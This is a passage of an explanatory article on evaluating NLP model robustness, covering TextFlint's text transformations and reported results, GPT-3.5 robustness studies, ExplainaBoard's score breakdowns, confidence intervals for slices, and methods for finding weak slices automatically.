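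This is one reason why so many transformations suit a single task. An extreme case is SwapMultiPOS, which turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence is close to nonsense, so it would be useless for testing reading comprehension, but it works well for testing part-of-speech tagging. "Imponderable" can be a noun or an adjective, and its position shows that it must be a noun here. Other transformations need information that only one task's dataset provides. For example, RevTgt cannot run on an ordinary film review, because nobody has marked which feature is the target.

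Task-specific rules also test the main difficulty of a task. A program that finds names must recognize names it has never seen, so the OOV ("out of vocabulary") transformation replaces familiar names with unfamiliar ones. For reading comprehension, ModifyPos moves the sentence containing the answer to another place in the passage. Overlap generates new sentence pairs like those in HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test of word overlap, instead of editing existing pairs, so there is no original score to compare with the result.

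The linguistic labels describe how an edit works, which is not always what it tests. TextFlint files RevTgt under sentence structure because it replaces one adjective with another and leaves the grammar alone. But a model that fails on "Terrible burgers" has misjudged an opinion, so a developer who sees a low syntax score in its report and tries to improve the model's grammar may be fixing the wrong thing.

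### Three edits to a restaurant review

RevTgt and two related transformations, RevNon and AddDiff, come from an earlier test set by members of the same university. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) suspected that models for aspect-based sentiment analysis were ignoring the aspect. They examined the most widely used dataset for the task, the SemEval 2014 laptop and restaurant reviews. In about 80% of the restaurant test items, the writer felt the same way about every feature the review mentioned. A model could get these items right by judging the overall sentiment of the review, without connecting "tasty" to "burgers".

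To separate the target from everything else, they wrote up to three new versions of each review:

| Version | Text | Correct answer for the burgers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries." | Positive |
| RevTgt (reverse the target) | "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries." | Negative |
| RevNon (reverse the non-targets) | "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries." | Positive |
| AddDiff (add different opinions) | "Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!" | Positive |

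For RevTgt, the program looks up antonyms of "tasty" in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that links words by meaning. It discards those with a different part of speech, prefers words that already occur in the dataset, and picks one of the remaining words at random. If it finds no suitable antonym, it adds "not". It then checks the conjunction and changes "and" to "but", since "Terrible burgers, and crispy fries" sounds odd.

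RevNon does the same to every other feature that shares the target's sentiment. Where the writer already disliked a feature, RevNon strengthens the complaint, for example from "poor" to "extremely poor". AddDiff appends one to three phrases taken from the dataset, such as "tables are uncomfortably close". These phrases are always about features that the review had not mentioned, and their sentiment differs from the target's.

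The three edits expose different failures. In this example, a model that always predicts "positive" fails only RevTgt, while one that predicts "negative" whenever a review contains a harsh word fails only RevNon and AddDiff. Xing and colleagues therefore proposed the Aspect Robustness Score, which counts a review as correct only if the model gets the original and all of its new versions right.

The researchers tested nine models, including a version of BERT whose input didn't specify which feature to judge. The table shows accuracy on restaurant reviews before and after each edit. The last column compares accuracy on the original reviews with the Aspect Robustness Score.

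| Model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff | All versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without the target | 90% → 45% | 90% → 57% | 81% → 31% | 81% → 11% |
| BERT | 90% → 63% | 91% → 83% | 83% → 79% | 83% → 55% |
| BERT with extra training on reviews | 92% → 73% | 93% → 82% | 87% → 80% | 87% → 59% |

The first row confirms the suspicion about the dataset. A model that was not given the question scored 81% on the original test, only two points below ordinary BERT. The gap between the two models was clearly larger on the altered reviews.

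The last column exaggerates the drop, though, because its first number counts one answer per review, while its second requires the model to get the original and every edited version right. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the originals and on each of the three kinds of edited review, so the edits don't lower its accuracy. If it always fails on the same reviews, its Aspect Robustness Score is 90%. If its failures are independent, the score is 66%, and if they never fall on the same review, it is 60%. The 70-point drop from 81% to 11%, the largest that Xing and colleagues report, comes from this uneven comparison. The 50-point drop on AddDiff alone is better evidence because both of its numbers count one answer per review.

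Human judges accepted more than 92% of the new items as fluent and about 94–95% as having the intended sentiment, and annotators repaired the rest. The most common fault was a wrong antonym, as when the program changed a laptop's weight from "light" to "dark". The program could not reverse some complaints, such as "a 2-hour wait", because they contain no opinion word.

TextFlint's versions run automatically on whatever reviews a tester supplies, so nobody corrects the output by hand. In the documentation's example, "BEST spicy tuna roll, great asian salad", RevTgt changes "BEST" to "BAD", and RevNon changes the second half to "not great asian salad". AddDiff adds complaints from the SemEval training reviews or the user's own list. In the example, it adds that the place is packed, the seats by the entrance are drafty and the service is bad.

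The same edits can produce training data. When Xing and colleagues trained BERT on altered reviews as well as the originals, its Aspect Robustness Score on restaurants rose from 55% to 75%. Training on a different set of real reviews, each expressing different opinions about at least two features, raised it to 63%. Some of the extra gain from the altered reviews may come from the model learning patterns in the edits. For instance, AddDiff always puts contrary opinions at the end, so a model could learn to ignore the end of a review.

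### Slices

The original TextFlint has four general-purpose slices, selected by properties of the text alone. The length slice counts the words in each item, sorts the items by that count, and keeps a fifth of them from one end of the list. In TextFlint's own example, "I love textflint" scores 3 and "I love textflint very much" scores 5. The fluency slice does the same with perplexity, which gives testers two small test sets, one of smooth sentences and one of awkward ones.

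TextFlint's phrase slice keeps only items that contain a word from either a list of negations or a list of question words. With the question word list, it keeps "Who is Jack" and leaves out "I am Jack".

TextFlint's gender slice also relies on lists of first names and of words such as "he", "boy" and "husband" or "she", "girl" and "wife". A tester can select items that mention only men, only women, both or neither. Word lists are fast and easy to inspect, but crude. The male list includes "gentle", perhaps a fragment of "gentleman", so a sentence about a gentle breeze can end up in the slice about men. A difference of a point or two between the male and female slices could therefore come from the lists, or from other differences between the sentences about men and those about women.

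A transformation avoids that second problem by keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. TextFlint's Prejudice transformation can replace all the male names in a text with female ones, or the reverse. Its results can still mislead if the new names are rarer in the training data.

### Chains

Real text often has more than one problem, so TextFlint can apply several transformations in a row. In the configuration file, a transformation listed on its own, such as "Ocr", produces one altered test set. Two listed together in brackets, such as "InsertAdv" and "SwapNamedEnt", form a pipeline that first inserts an adverb and then replaces the names in the resulting sentence. Chaining 80 transformations in pairs or longer sequences gives what Gui and colleagues call thousands of combinations.

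Chained edits usually lower accuracy more than single ones. In the restaurant data, Xing and colleagues found that RevNon lowered BERT's accuracy by 8 points, AddDiff by 4, and both together by 15. If the combination caused errors only on reviews that BERT already got wrong after one of the edits alone, the drop would be at most 12 points. The larger drop suggests that BERT gets some reviews right after either edit alone but wrong after both.

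Gui and colleagues report a similar effect for TENER, a model that finds names. Combining unfamiliar names with spelling errors lowered its F1 by 45.56 points, compared with a reported 20.18 for unfamiliar names alone and 11.03 for spelling errors alone. But the 20.18 figure seems to belong to a different model. In their main results, unfamiliar names lowered TENER's F1 by 35.68 points, so the separate drops add up to 46.71, slightly more than the combined drop. Across all ten models in that experiment, the average combined drop was 32 points, while the average separate drops add up to 40.

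A chain of edits also makes failures harder to explain. If a model fails on a sentence with an unfamiliar name and a misspelled verb, the tester cannot tell from that result alone which edit was responsible. To find out, the tester has to run the model on the same sentence with each edit applied separately.

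## What TextFlint's measurements found

In the 2021 paper that introduced TextFlint, Gui and colleagues ran 95 models on their 6,903 altered datasets, in more than 67,000 evaluations. Each model was tested only on its own task, with an average of about 700 evaluations per model. The models ranged from older statistical programs to BERT and its successors. All predate ChatGPT, so their scores don't describe current models.

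Almost all the models did worse on altered text. The table gives results for five tasks, averaged over eight or ten models, with BERT's figures beside them. Sentiment and inference scores are accuracy in percent, and the rest are F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Task | Edit | Average, before → after | BERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about one feature | RevTgt: reverses the opinion in question | 86.83 → 31.16 | 90.44 → 37.17 |
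| | RevNon: reverses the other opinions | 87.78 → 67.73 | 90.55 → 52.46 |
| | AddDiff: adds contrary opinions | 86.83 → 66.55 | 90.44 → 55.96 |
| Finding names | CrossCategory: swaps in a name from another category | 91.06 → 44.28 | 91.42 → 44.42 |
| | OOV: swaps in an unfamiliar name | 91.06 → 64.32 | 91.42 → 68.71 |
| | ConcatSent: joins several sentences together | 91.07 → 89.45 | 91.43 → 89.91 |
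| Language inference | NumWord: changes a number | 86.00 → 50.60 | 82.97 → 49.16 |
| | AddSent: adds an irrelevant sentence | 87.12 → 61.52 | 84.43 → 55.27 |
| | SwapAnt: swaps in an antonym | 88.58 → 65.25 | 85.10 → 55.69 |
| Reading comprehension | AddSentDiverse: adds a distracting sentence | 83.07 → 32.53 | 87.09 → 32.47 |
| | PerturbAnswer: rewords the text around the answer | 83.09 → 70.51 | 87.13 → 75.40 |
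| | ModifyPos: moves the sentence with the answer | 83.65 → 82.57 | 87.68 → 87.25 |
| Chinese word segmentation | SwapContraction: creates long proper names | 92.26 → 86.43 | not tested |

Reversing the opinion in question lowered the sentiment models' scores the most. They averaged 31%, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random, and all seven models that did not use BERT scored between 18% and 29%. The models fell below chance because they mostly kept their old answers, which the edit had made wrong.

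Adding one distracting sentence to each passage also changed the ranking of reading comprehension models. On the original passages, ALBERT, a successor to BERT, had an F1 score of 91, and an older program called DrQA had 80. With the added sentence, both scored about 40.5. DrQA went from seven points below BERT to eight points above it.

Gui and colleagues concluded that most of the models were "almost unusable in real scenarios". These scores alone don't support that, because ordinary text isn't made up entirely of sentences designed to make models fail. If a tenth of a company's reviews resembled the RevTgt items and the rest resembled the originals, the average model would get about 81% of them right (0.9 × 87% + 0.1 × 31%). That is a real loss, but whether it makes a model unusable depends on the job.

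### The headline about BERT

The paper's abstract reports that BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on tasks such as identifying sentiment about one feature, finding names, and language inference. The published results support this for sentiment, where BERT's score fell 53 points when the opinion was reversed. For names, the largest drop was 47 points, or 51% of the original score, so the claim holds only as a relative decline.

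The abstract's claim does not hold for the paper's natural language inference results. The most damaging single edit, changing a number, lowered BERT's accuracy by 34 points. Changing a number and swapping in synonyms together lowered it by 39 points, or 47% of its original accuracy. Reading comprehension would have been a better example, since adding a distracting sentence lowered BERT's F1 by 55 points, but the abstract does not mention that task.

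The 53-point drop in the sentiment figure also needs a qualification, because it belongs to BERT-base, which probably was not given the feature it was supposed to judge. Gui and colleagues list this version alongside "BERT+aspect", and the names suggest that only the second received the feature. BERT+aspect fell from 90% to 63%, which is still a large drop, but about half the size.

### Why some edits hurt more than others

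General-purpose edits lowered scores less than most of the task-specific ones did. Swapping words for synonyms lowered average inference accuracy by 6 points, while changing a number lowered it by 35. Spelling errors lowered the average F1 for finding names by 14 points, while the CrossCategory edit lowered it by 47. These results fit Gui and colleagues' case for task-specific edits.

Part of the difference in score drops comes from whether an edit changes the gold label. A model that ignores the edit and repeats its earlier answer loses nothing if the label stays the same, as it should with a synonym, but gets wrong every item it previously got right if the label changes. RevTgt and the inference version of SwapAnt change the label, so a model that ignores edits loses far more accuracy on them than on typing errors.

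Some label-preserving edits lowered scores just as much, though. AddSentDiverse leaves the right answer in place but still lowered scores by 50 points, presumably because the added sentence gives the model another place to look for the answer. ModifyPos lowered them by about one point, although it applies only to reading comprehension. Gui and colleagues cite ConcatSent as a general edit that misses the main weaknesses of name-finding models, but elsewhere in the paper they class it as specific to name-finding. So it is probably more useful to classify edits by whether they disturb the evidence the models relied on than by how many tasks they suit.

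How much a score drops also depends on how the task is scored. Chinese is written without spaces, so a word segmentation model has to work out where each word ends. One edit, SwapName, replaces the name Xiao Ming with Xiang Ming in a sentence about waving to him, because the character for "Xiang" can join the one before it to form the word "towards". The average F1 fell by only 3 points, and none of the five edits in the published results lowered it by more than 6. But F1 counts every word in the sentence. If a sentence has 20 words and the model wrongly joins the start of the name to the word before it, 18 words are still right and F1 is still 90. A sentiment model gives one answer per item, so a single mistake makes the whole item wrong. We therefore can't conclude from these small drops that the segmentation models were more robust than the sentiment models.

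All ten models scored between 41 and 47 on CrossCategory, although their scores with unfamiliar names ranged from 44 to 73. Because the models differed so much less on CrossCategory, the test items themselves may be limiting the scores. A name from the wrong category can make a sentence ambiguous, so a human reader might also disagree with the gold label.

### Three commercial services

Gui and colleagues also tested the name-finding services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold at the time. They scored the services only on persons, locations and organizations, because the services and the dataset used different sets of categories.

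| Service | Original text | CrossCategory | Unfamiliar names | Longer names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 69.68 | 33.01 | 56.27 | 57.63 |
| Google | 59.14 | 28.30 | 48.53 | 53.40 |
| Microsoft | 82.69 | 43.37 | 60.18 | 52.51 |

A customer choosing by the original scores would have picked Microsoft, which led Google by more than 23 points. When TextFlint replaced abbreviations with full names, such as "USTC" with "University of Science and Technology of China", Microsoft came last. That result would matter to someone who needed to find organizations in legal documents, where full names are common. Misspelled names lowered scores less, by 7 points on average, though Google lost nearly 12.

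The low starting scores are partly a measurement problem. Gui and colleagues read 100 of the errors by hand and found that many of the names were part of longer names. Google's service lost points for marking these inner names because the dataset did not mark them. Amazon's service recognized people well but confused locations with organizations.

### Slices and swapped names

Slicing the test data exposed very little weakness compared with editing it. On MNLI, the eight inference models averaged 86.9% on the most fluent fifth of the items and 86.3% on the least fluent fifth. They averaged 88.1% on the shortest fifth and 85.3% on the longest. Each fifth has about 2,000 items, so chance could produce a gap of two points. The 2.8-point gap between short and long items is therefore probably real, but the 0.6-point gap between more and less fluent items could easily be noise.

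The gaps are small partly because a slice only selects items from the existing test. The same crowd workers wrote the long items and the short ones, so shortcuts that help a model on one slice usually help it on the other. The size of the gap also depends on which property defines the slice. Gururangan and colleagues found a gap of about 21 points when they separated easy items from hard ones using a classifier that never saw the premise. Length and fluency have less to do with how these models reach their answers.

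A shortcut may explain why the models averaged 88.3% on items with a negation but 85.4% on items with a question word. Gui and colleagues infer that the models handle negation better than questions. But crowd workers often used negation when they wrote contradictions, so a model could do well on those items by treating it as a sign of contradiction, without understanding it.

The results on gender seem to conflict. The models scored 2 points higher on items about women than on items about men. Yet when TextFlint replaced the names in a text with female names, accuracy fell by roughly 10% in inference and in coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. Gui and colleagues suggest that the models had rarely seen the new names in training. If so, equally rare male names should lower accuracy by a similar amount, and researchers would have to test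 that before calling the result a bias against women.

### Combined edits

The claim that combined edits lowered TENER's score by more than the two separate edits added together relies on a 20.18-point drop that belongs to another model, Pooled-Flair. In Gui and colleagues' table of combined edits, several rows for unfamiliar names appear next to the wrong model, but this doesn't affect the average.

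With those rows put back in order, none of the ten name-finding models lost more from the combined edits than from the two separate losses added together. Of the eight inference models, only RoBERTa-large did, losing 41.6 points from changed numbers and synonyms combined, compared with 39.3 for the two losses added together. On average, the inference models lost 37.7 points from the combination, compared with 41.9 for the sum of the separate losses.

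This would be expected if the edits often cause models to get the same items wrong. An item that a model would get wrong after each edit alone counts twice in the sum but only once in the combination. Combining edits still makes the test harder, but adding synonyms to the changed numbers did not lower the score of ALBERT-xxlarge, the larger ALBERT model in the inference tests. It scored 46.8% with changed numbers alone and 47.0% with both edits.

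### A retraining gain that was not one

Gui and colleagues also retrained their ten sentiment models on altered reviews and tested them on three kinds of altered restaurant review. Average accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on RevTgt and from 65% to 74% on AddDiff, but fell on RevNon. They report that retraining "significantly improved performance" on all three, and they give the RevNon average as rising from 68.23% to 72.96%, but the ten retrained scores in the same table average 66.18%.

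BERT-base's result on AddDiff is more troubling because its accuracy rose from 59.03% to 76.26% while its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, fell from 47.23 to 28.84. A model that had learned to tell the labels apart should have improved on both.

Suppose instead that a model gives every review the same label, and that this label is right for a fraction p of the reviews. For that label, precision is p and recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The other two labels have an F1 of 0, since the model never uses them. The macro-F1 is therefore:

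(1/3) × 2p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.7626, this gives (1/3) × 1.5252 / 1.7626 = 0.2884, or 28.84 on the paper's scale, which is exactly BERT's score after retraining. A model would get the same 17-point gain in accuracy by ignoring the review and always giving the most common answer.

Two other models show the same pattern. The table gives accuracy and then macro-F1 after retraining.

| Retrained model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff | Same score as always answering |
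|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.76 / 9.57 | 78.52 / 29.32 | 76.26 / 28.84 | "Positive" |
| MemNet | 16.76 / 9.57 | 78.52 / 29.32 | 76.27 / 28.85 | "Positive" |
| MGAN | 76.26 / 28.84 | 14.09 / 8.23 | 16.76 / 9.57 | "Negative" |
| BERT+aspect | 72.61 / 51.71 | 72.50 / 51.08 | 92.21 / 74.66 | Neither |

All nine results for the first three models fit the formula to within rounding. They are also consistent with each other. Most restaurant reviews in the test are positive about the feature in question, and RevTgt turns those into negative ones, so a model that always answers "positive" does badly on RevTgt and well on the other two. MGAN has the opposite profile and probably learned only to answer "negative", even though its accuracy on RevTgt rose from 15% to 76%, the largest gain in the table.

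Retraining helped some models. BERT+aspect improved on all three edits in both accuracy and macro-F1, and its accuracy on AddDiff rose from 78% to 92%. The same kind of training data had also raised the Aspect Robustness Score of Xing and colleagues' BERT. A model that always gives the same answer could not have raised that score, because no single label is right for both a positive review and its reversed version. Most likely, training went wrong for three of Gui and colleagues' models, and averaging the results hid this.

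Always answering "positive" is also a useful baseline for the results before retraining. It would score 76% on the original reviews used for RevTgt and AddDiff, only five points below MemNet's 81%. After the edits, the models' average accuracy on RevNon and AddDiff was about 67%, below the 79% and 76% that the constant answer would score. Their average macro-F1 scores were 45 and 49, against 29 for the constant answer, so they could still tell the labels apart to some extent. Accuracy hardly reflects this because most of the labels are positive.

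### GPT-3.5 on the same tests

BERT and its contemporaries had to learn each task from a labeled training set, and many of their shortcuts came from those sets. GPT-3.5 could attempt a task from instructions alone. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested whether that made it more robust. They ran OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 21 datasets covering nine tasks, using about 116,000 test items and 66 of TextFlint's transformations.

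For each dataset, they tried many prompts, kept the three that worked best, and averaged their results. Some prompts contained only instructions, and others included one or three solved examples. The table compares the model with BERT models trained for each task, using BERT+aspect for the restaurant reviews.

| Test | BERT | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, distracting sentence (F1) | 87 → 32 | 67 → 56 | 90 → 68 |
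| Inference, irrelevant sentence | 84 → 55 | 65 → 34 | 74 → 38 |
| Inference, antonym | 85 → 56 | 68 → 78 | 96 → 90 |
| Inference, changed number | 83 → 46 | 68 → 40 | 75 → 42 |
| Restaurant review, opinion reversed | 90 → 65 | 89 → 55 | 93 → 71 |
| Restaurant review, contrary opinions added | 90 → 81 | 89 → 55 | 93 → 89 |
| Finding names, CrossCategory (F1) | 91 → 44 | 50 → 26 | 58 → 31 |

GPT-3.5 handled distracting sentences in reading comprehension and antonyms in inference much better than BERT. It did worse with irrelevant sentences in inference, where its accuracy fell almost to chance. On SNLI, an inference dataset, it scored 67% on the original items without examples in the prompt, and 34.11% with the irrelevant sentence added. Its accuracy varied by several points across three prompts before the edit, but by only a few hundredths of a point afterward. That would make sense if the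 added sentence led the model to give nearly every item the same label, which would also score about a third on SNLI.

On restaurant reviews with contrary opinions added, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 55% with no solved examples to 89% with three. Without examples, accuracy also differed greatly between the three prompts, with a standard deviation of 20 points. GPT-3.5 could therefore separate opinions about the burgers from opinions about the service, but a user who asked in the wrong way would often have received a wrong answer.

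Chen and colleagues summarize the inference results as a performance drop of up to 35.74%. That figure is in percentage points. The score fell from 73.66% to 37.92%, a relative decline of 49%. Their results also include a larger drop on SNLI, where the antonym edit lowered accuracy with three examples from 95% to 45%.

They also describe GPT-3.5 as more sensitive to numbers than models trained for the task, but in most of their results it was less sensitive. On the MNLI items in the table, changing a number lowered GPT-3.5's score by 28 to 43 points, depending on how many examples it received. The four trained models lost 36 to 45 points.

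The most extreme result comes from MRPC, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. When TextFlint changed a number, BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 0%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 75% to 94% with no examples in its prompt. Chen and colleagues explain that another edit to this dataset, the antonym swap, turns pairs that all match into pairs that all conflict. The number edit appears to do the same. If so, a model that always answers "same" would go from 100% to 0%, and one that always answers "different" would go from 0% to 100%.

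So a collapse or an improvement on this test means little by itself. The average of the scores before and after the edit is a fairer measure, because a model that always gives the same answer then gets 50%, whichever answer it picks. BERT averages 46% and GPT-3.5 about 85%. GPT-3.5's answers depended on the numbers, whereas BERT seems to have called almost every pair the same because the sentences shared nearly all their words.

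GPT-3.5 scored too low at finding names for a small drop to count as robustness. On the ACE 2005 dataset, its F1 rose from 37 to 70 when TextFlint swapped in unfamiliar names, an edit meant to make the task harder. The original test probably required something the prompt didn't explain, and the edit happened to remove that difficulty. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues gave the model three example film reviews, its accuracy on the unaltered reviews fell from about 92% to 86%, partly because it kept answering "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" were allowed.

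### Six GPT models compared

A few weeks later, the same research group asked whether robustness had improved from one OpenAI model to the next. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same 21 datasets to test six models, from the original GPT-3 to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. They found that ability had improved on some tasks and declined on others, and robustness had not clearly improved.

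On the inference task, which model was more robust depended on the edit. With no examples in the prompt, adding irrelevant sentences lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's score from 69% to 60% and text-davinci-003's from 65% to 34%. Changing numbers hurt gpt-3.5-turbo more, lowering its score from 69% to 19%, compared with 68% to 40% for text-davinci-003. Averaging over the two edits would hide these differences, putting the models within three points of each other.

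Adding examples to the prompt could also raise accuracy on the original test while lowering it on the altered one. Going from no examples to three raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the original MNLI items from 69% to 73%, but lowered it from 60% to 43% on items with the irrelevant sentence added. A company that chose its prompt by the original score would therefore have picked the less robust one. Perhaps the model learned from the examples what a normal item looks like, and then had more trouble with items that broke the pattern.

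Other differences between the models come from how they phrase their answers. In reading comprehension without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo matched the reference answer exactly 28% of the time. Ye and colleagues note that it tended to reply in full sentences, which often contained the right answer but did not match it word for word. With three examples, it gave short answers and its exact-match score rose to 64%.

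The two studies also disagree about the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model has to decide which of two candidates a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Chen and colleagues reported that swapping the genders in these sentences lowered text-davinci-003's score to 36.99%, while the much weaker text-davinci-001 scored 47.96%. They suggested that gaining capability had meant losing "some careful judgment".

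Ye and colleagues give 63.01% and 52.04% for the same two models on the same test. For each model, the two papers' figures add up to exactly 100%, and so do the other seven pairs the papers share. With only two possible answers, this happens when one paper grades every item against the wrong candidate. The later figures are more plausible because they are close to the models' scores on the other versions of the test. If they are right, the stronger model also did better after the swap, and there is no longer evidence for a loss of judgment on this edit.

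Neither study is an independent check on TextFlint, because its developers took part in both. Ye and colleagues also largely reuse the earlier figures for the text-davinci models. They tested two of the six models on only 100 items per dataset, which gives most of those scores a margin of error of six to ten points. OpenAI released GPT-4 during their study, but they could not yet test it through its API. Later work with a different tool, *FLUKE* (2025), found that large language models were more robust overall than smaller models trained for one task, but still brittle.

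## How ExplainaBoard breaks a score into parts

While TextFlint looks for weaknesses by making new test items, ExplainaBoard analyzes the answers a system has already given on an ordinary test and shows which kinds of item it got wrong. In *EXPLAINABOARD*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2021) describe a public leaderboard and a software package that people can run on their own results. They criticized the leaderboards of the time because a single number hides a system's strengths and weaknesses, users can't explore the results, and most leaderboards don't show how reliable their rankings are.

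### From answers to slices

A user starts with a file of the system's output for each test item, alongside the gold labels. The next step is to define attributes, which are properties used to group the items. For named entity recognition, they include the number of words in the name, the sentence length, the label (person, location or organization), and how often the name occurs in the training data. ExplainaBoard sorts the names into slices, or buckets, by attribute and computes a separate score for each bucket.

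Suppose two systems each find 918 of the 1,000 names in a test:

| Words in the name | Names in the test | System A finds | System B finds | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 95% | 93% | +2 |
| 2 | 300 | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 80% | 85% | −5 |
| 4 or more | 40 | 60% | 82.5% | −22.5 |

A leaderboard that counted the names found would show a tie, but someone who needs to find the full names of companies in contracts would probably want system B.

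This method makes no new items, so no edit can accidentally change the right answer. It also works on old results, without running the systems again. But slices usually differ in more than one way. Long names may also be rare names, or mostly organizations, so a low score on them doesn't prove that length is the problem. TextFlint's SwapLonger edit tests the effect of length more directly.

### Seven functions

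Most of ExplainaBoard's seven functions use these buckets. Single-system analysis draws a bar for the score in each bucket, such as those in the column for system A above. Pairwise analysis subtracts one system's scores from another's, as in the last column. Data bias analysis compares the datasets themselves on the same attributes, such as the average length of the names they contain. A system that struggles with long names will tend to score lower on a dataset that has more of them than on an otherwise similar one.

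Clicking on a bar opens an error table listing the names the system got wrong, each with its sentence, true label and predicted label. For a pair of systems, the table can show the items that one got right and the other got wrong. For a larger group, it can show the items that every system missed, which may be hard or mislabeled.

Users can also combine several systems, which ExplainaBoard does by majority vote on most tasks. If three systems were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. If they all failed on the same items, voting would not improve accuracy. The improvement from voting is therefore a rough measure of how much the systems' errors differ.

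Another function puts a confidence interval around each score, using a method called the bootstrap. If a bucket holds 50 names and the system found 40 of them, the software draws 50 results at random from the bucket, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some names appear more than once and others not at all. One sample of 50 might contain 38 successes and the next 43. After thousands of samples, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores, here about 68% to 90%. The bootstrap also works for measures such as F1 that have no simple formula for the margin of error.

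The last function checks calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a system gives 200 answers a probability of about 80%, then about 160 of them should be correct. If only 130 are, the system is overconfident by 15 points in that range. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to accept the confident answers automatically and send the rest to a person. ExplainaBoard offered the check only for classification tasks, because calibration is harder to define when the output is a structure such as a parsed sentence.

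### The best name finders of 2021

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the tool on the three best systems for CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names. The top system, LUKE, did worse on longer names. It also did worse than the runner-up, FLERT, on the names of people. A user who needed only people's names might therefore have been better off with FLERT, if the gap was larger than chance would produce.

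Combining LUKE, FLERT and the third system, FLAIR, gave an F1 of 94.65, a record for the dataset at the time. Liu and colleagues call the method a simple vote, but elsewhere they write that for names the tool combines outputs with a separate model called SpanNER. The score may be slightly too high, because the three systems were the ones that had done best on the same test items.

### How far to trust a slice

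If a model scores 80% on a slice of 50 items, the usual standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of about 11 points either side. Two such slices would have to differ by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, because both scores are uncertain.

Even these margins are too small. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees good results only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and both the formula and the bootstrap did worse on smaller samples. If a system gets all 50 items in a bucket right, both methods give an interval of zero width, as if no error were possible.

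Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian method. The Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100% for 50 right out of 50, and from 67% to 89% for 40 out of 50. Bowyer and colleagues also warn that related questions, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, a bucket of 50 long names could come from five articles that each mention one company ten times, and ordinary intervals would then be much too narrow.

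Two systems are easier to compare when they are tested on the same items, since only the items where their results differ matter. Suppose system A scores ten points higher than system B on a slice of 50 items because A alone got six right and B alone got one right. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

Looking at many slices makes false alarms likely. If each of ExplainaBoard's nine attributes for named entity recognition produced four buckets, a user would see 36 scores. Even if the system were equally good at everything, about two of the 36 would fall outside the 95% limits by chance. Dividing the permitted error rate by 36 corrects for this, but it widens the margin on a score of 80% from 50 items from 11 points to about 18, so a real weakness of 15 points could easily go unnoticed. It is usually better to look for suspicious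 slices in one half of the test and check them in the other half, or on new items.

More data won't reveal a failure if nobody has thought to break down the score by the right attribute. For example, a system might fail on names that are also ordinary words, such as "Apple" or "Will", and charts of its scores by name length or sentence length wouldn't show this.

ExplainaBoard also needs the outputs of other people's systems, which researchers did not normally release. Liu and colleagues therefore had to run for themselves 265 of the about 400 systems it covered. Burnell and colleagues later addressed the same problem by calling for item-by-item results.

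### Weak slices that nobody named in advance

Several researchers have tried to find the attributes automatically, with much of the early work on images. *Domino* (2022) groups images that look alike and that a model often gets wrong, so that a person can work out what they have in common. Its developers tested it on models with weaknesses planted in known groups of images, to see whether it found those groups. This tests the search fairly, but natural weaknesses may be less clearly defined than planted ones.

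In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested what people learn from such groups. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe where an object detection model failed. One description was "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then found other images that fit each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's usual level for that object.

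Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from *Domino*, 49% for groups from another method called PlaneSpot, and 35% for random samples of errors. Only the *Domino* groups did significantly better than the random samples.

A group that was easy to describe was no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit the description, the group revealed one 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the methods search for errors, so they may collect the pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the ones it got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats automatic discovery as a source of hypotheses, which someone should test on the complete slice.

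*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by grouping the items before looking at the model's results. A language model writes a short description of the ability that each item requires. A program then groups similar descriptions and keeps dividing the groups until it reaches single items. This produces a tree with the whole benchmark at the root and narrower abilities on each branch, to which the model's scores are then added. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the problems on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry.

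EvalTree reports a branch as weak if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that branch and on all of its larger sub-branches. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, EvalTree lists abstract algebra as a weakness rather than algebra as a whole. Because it tests many branches without correcting for the number of comparisons, some of the reported weaknesses could be due to chance.

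Zeng and colleagues checked their method in three ways:

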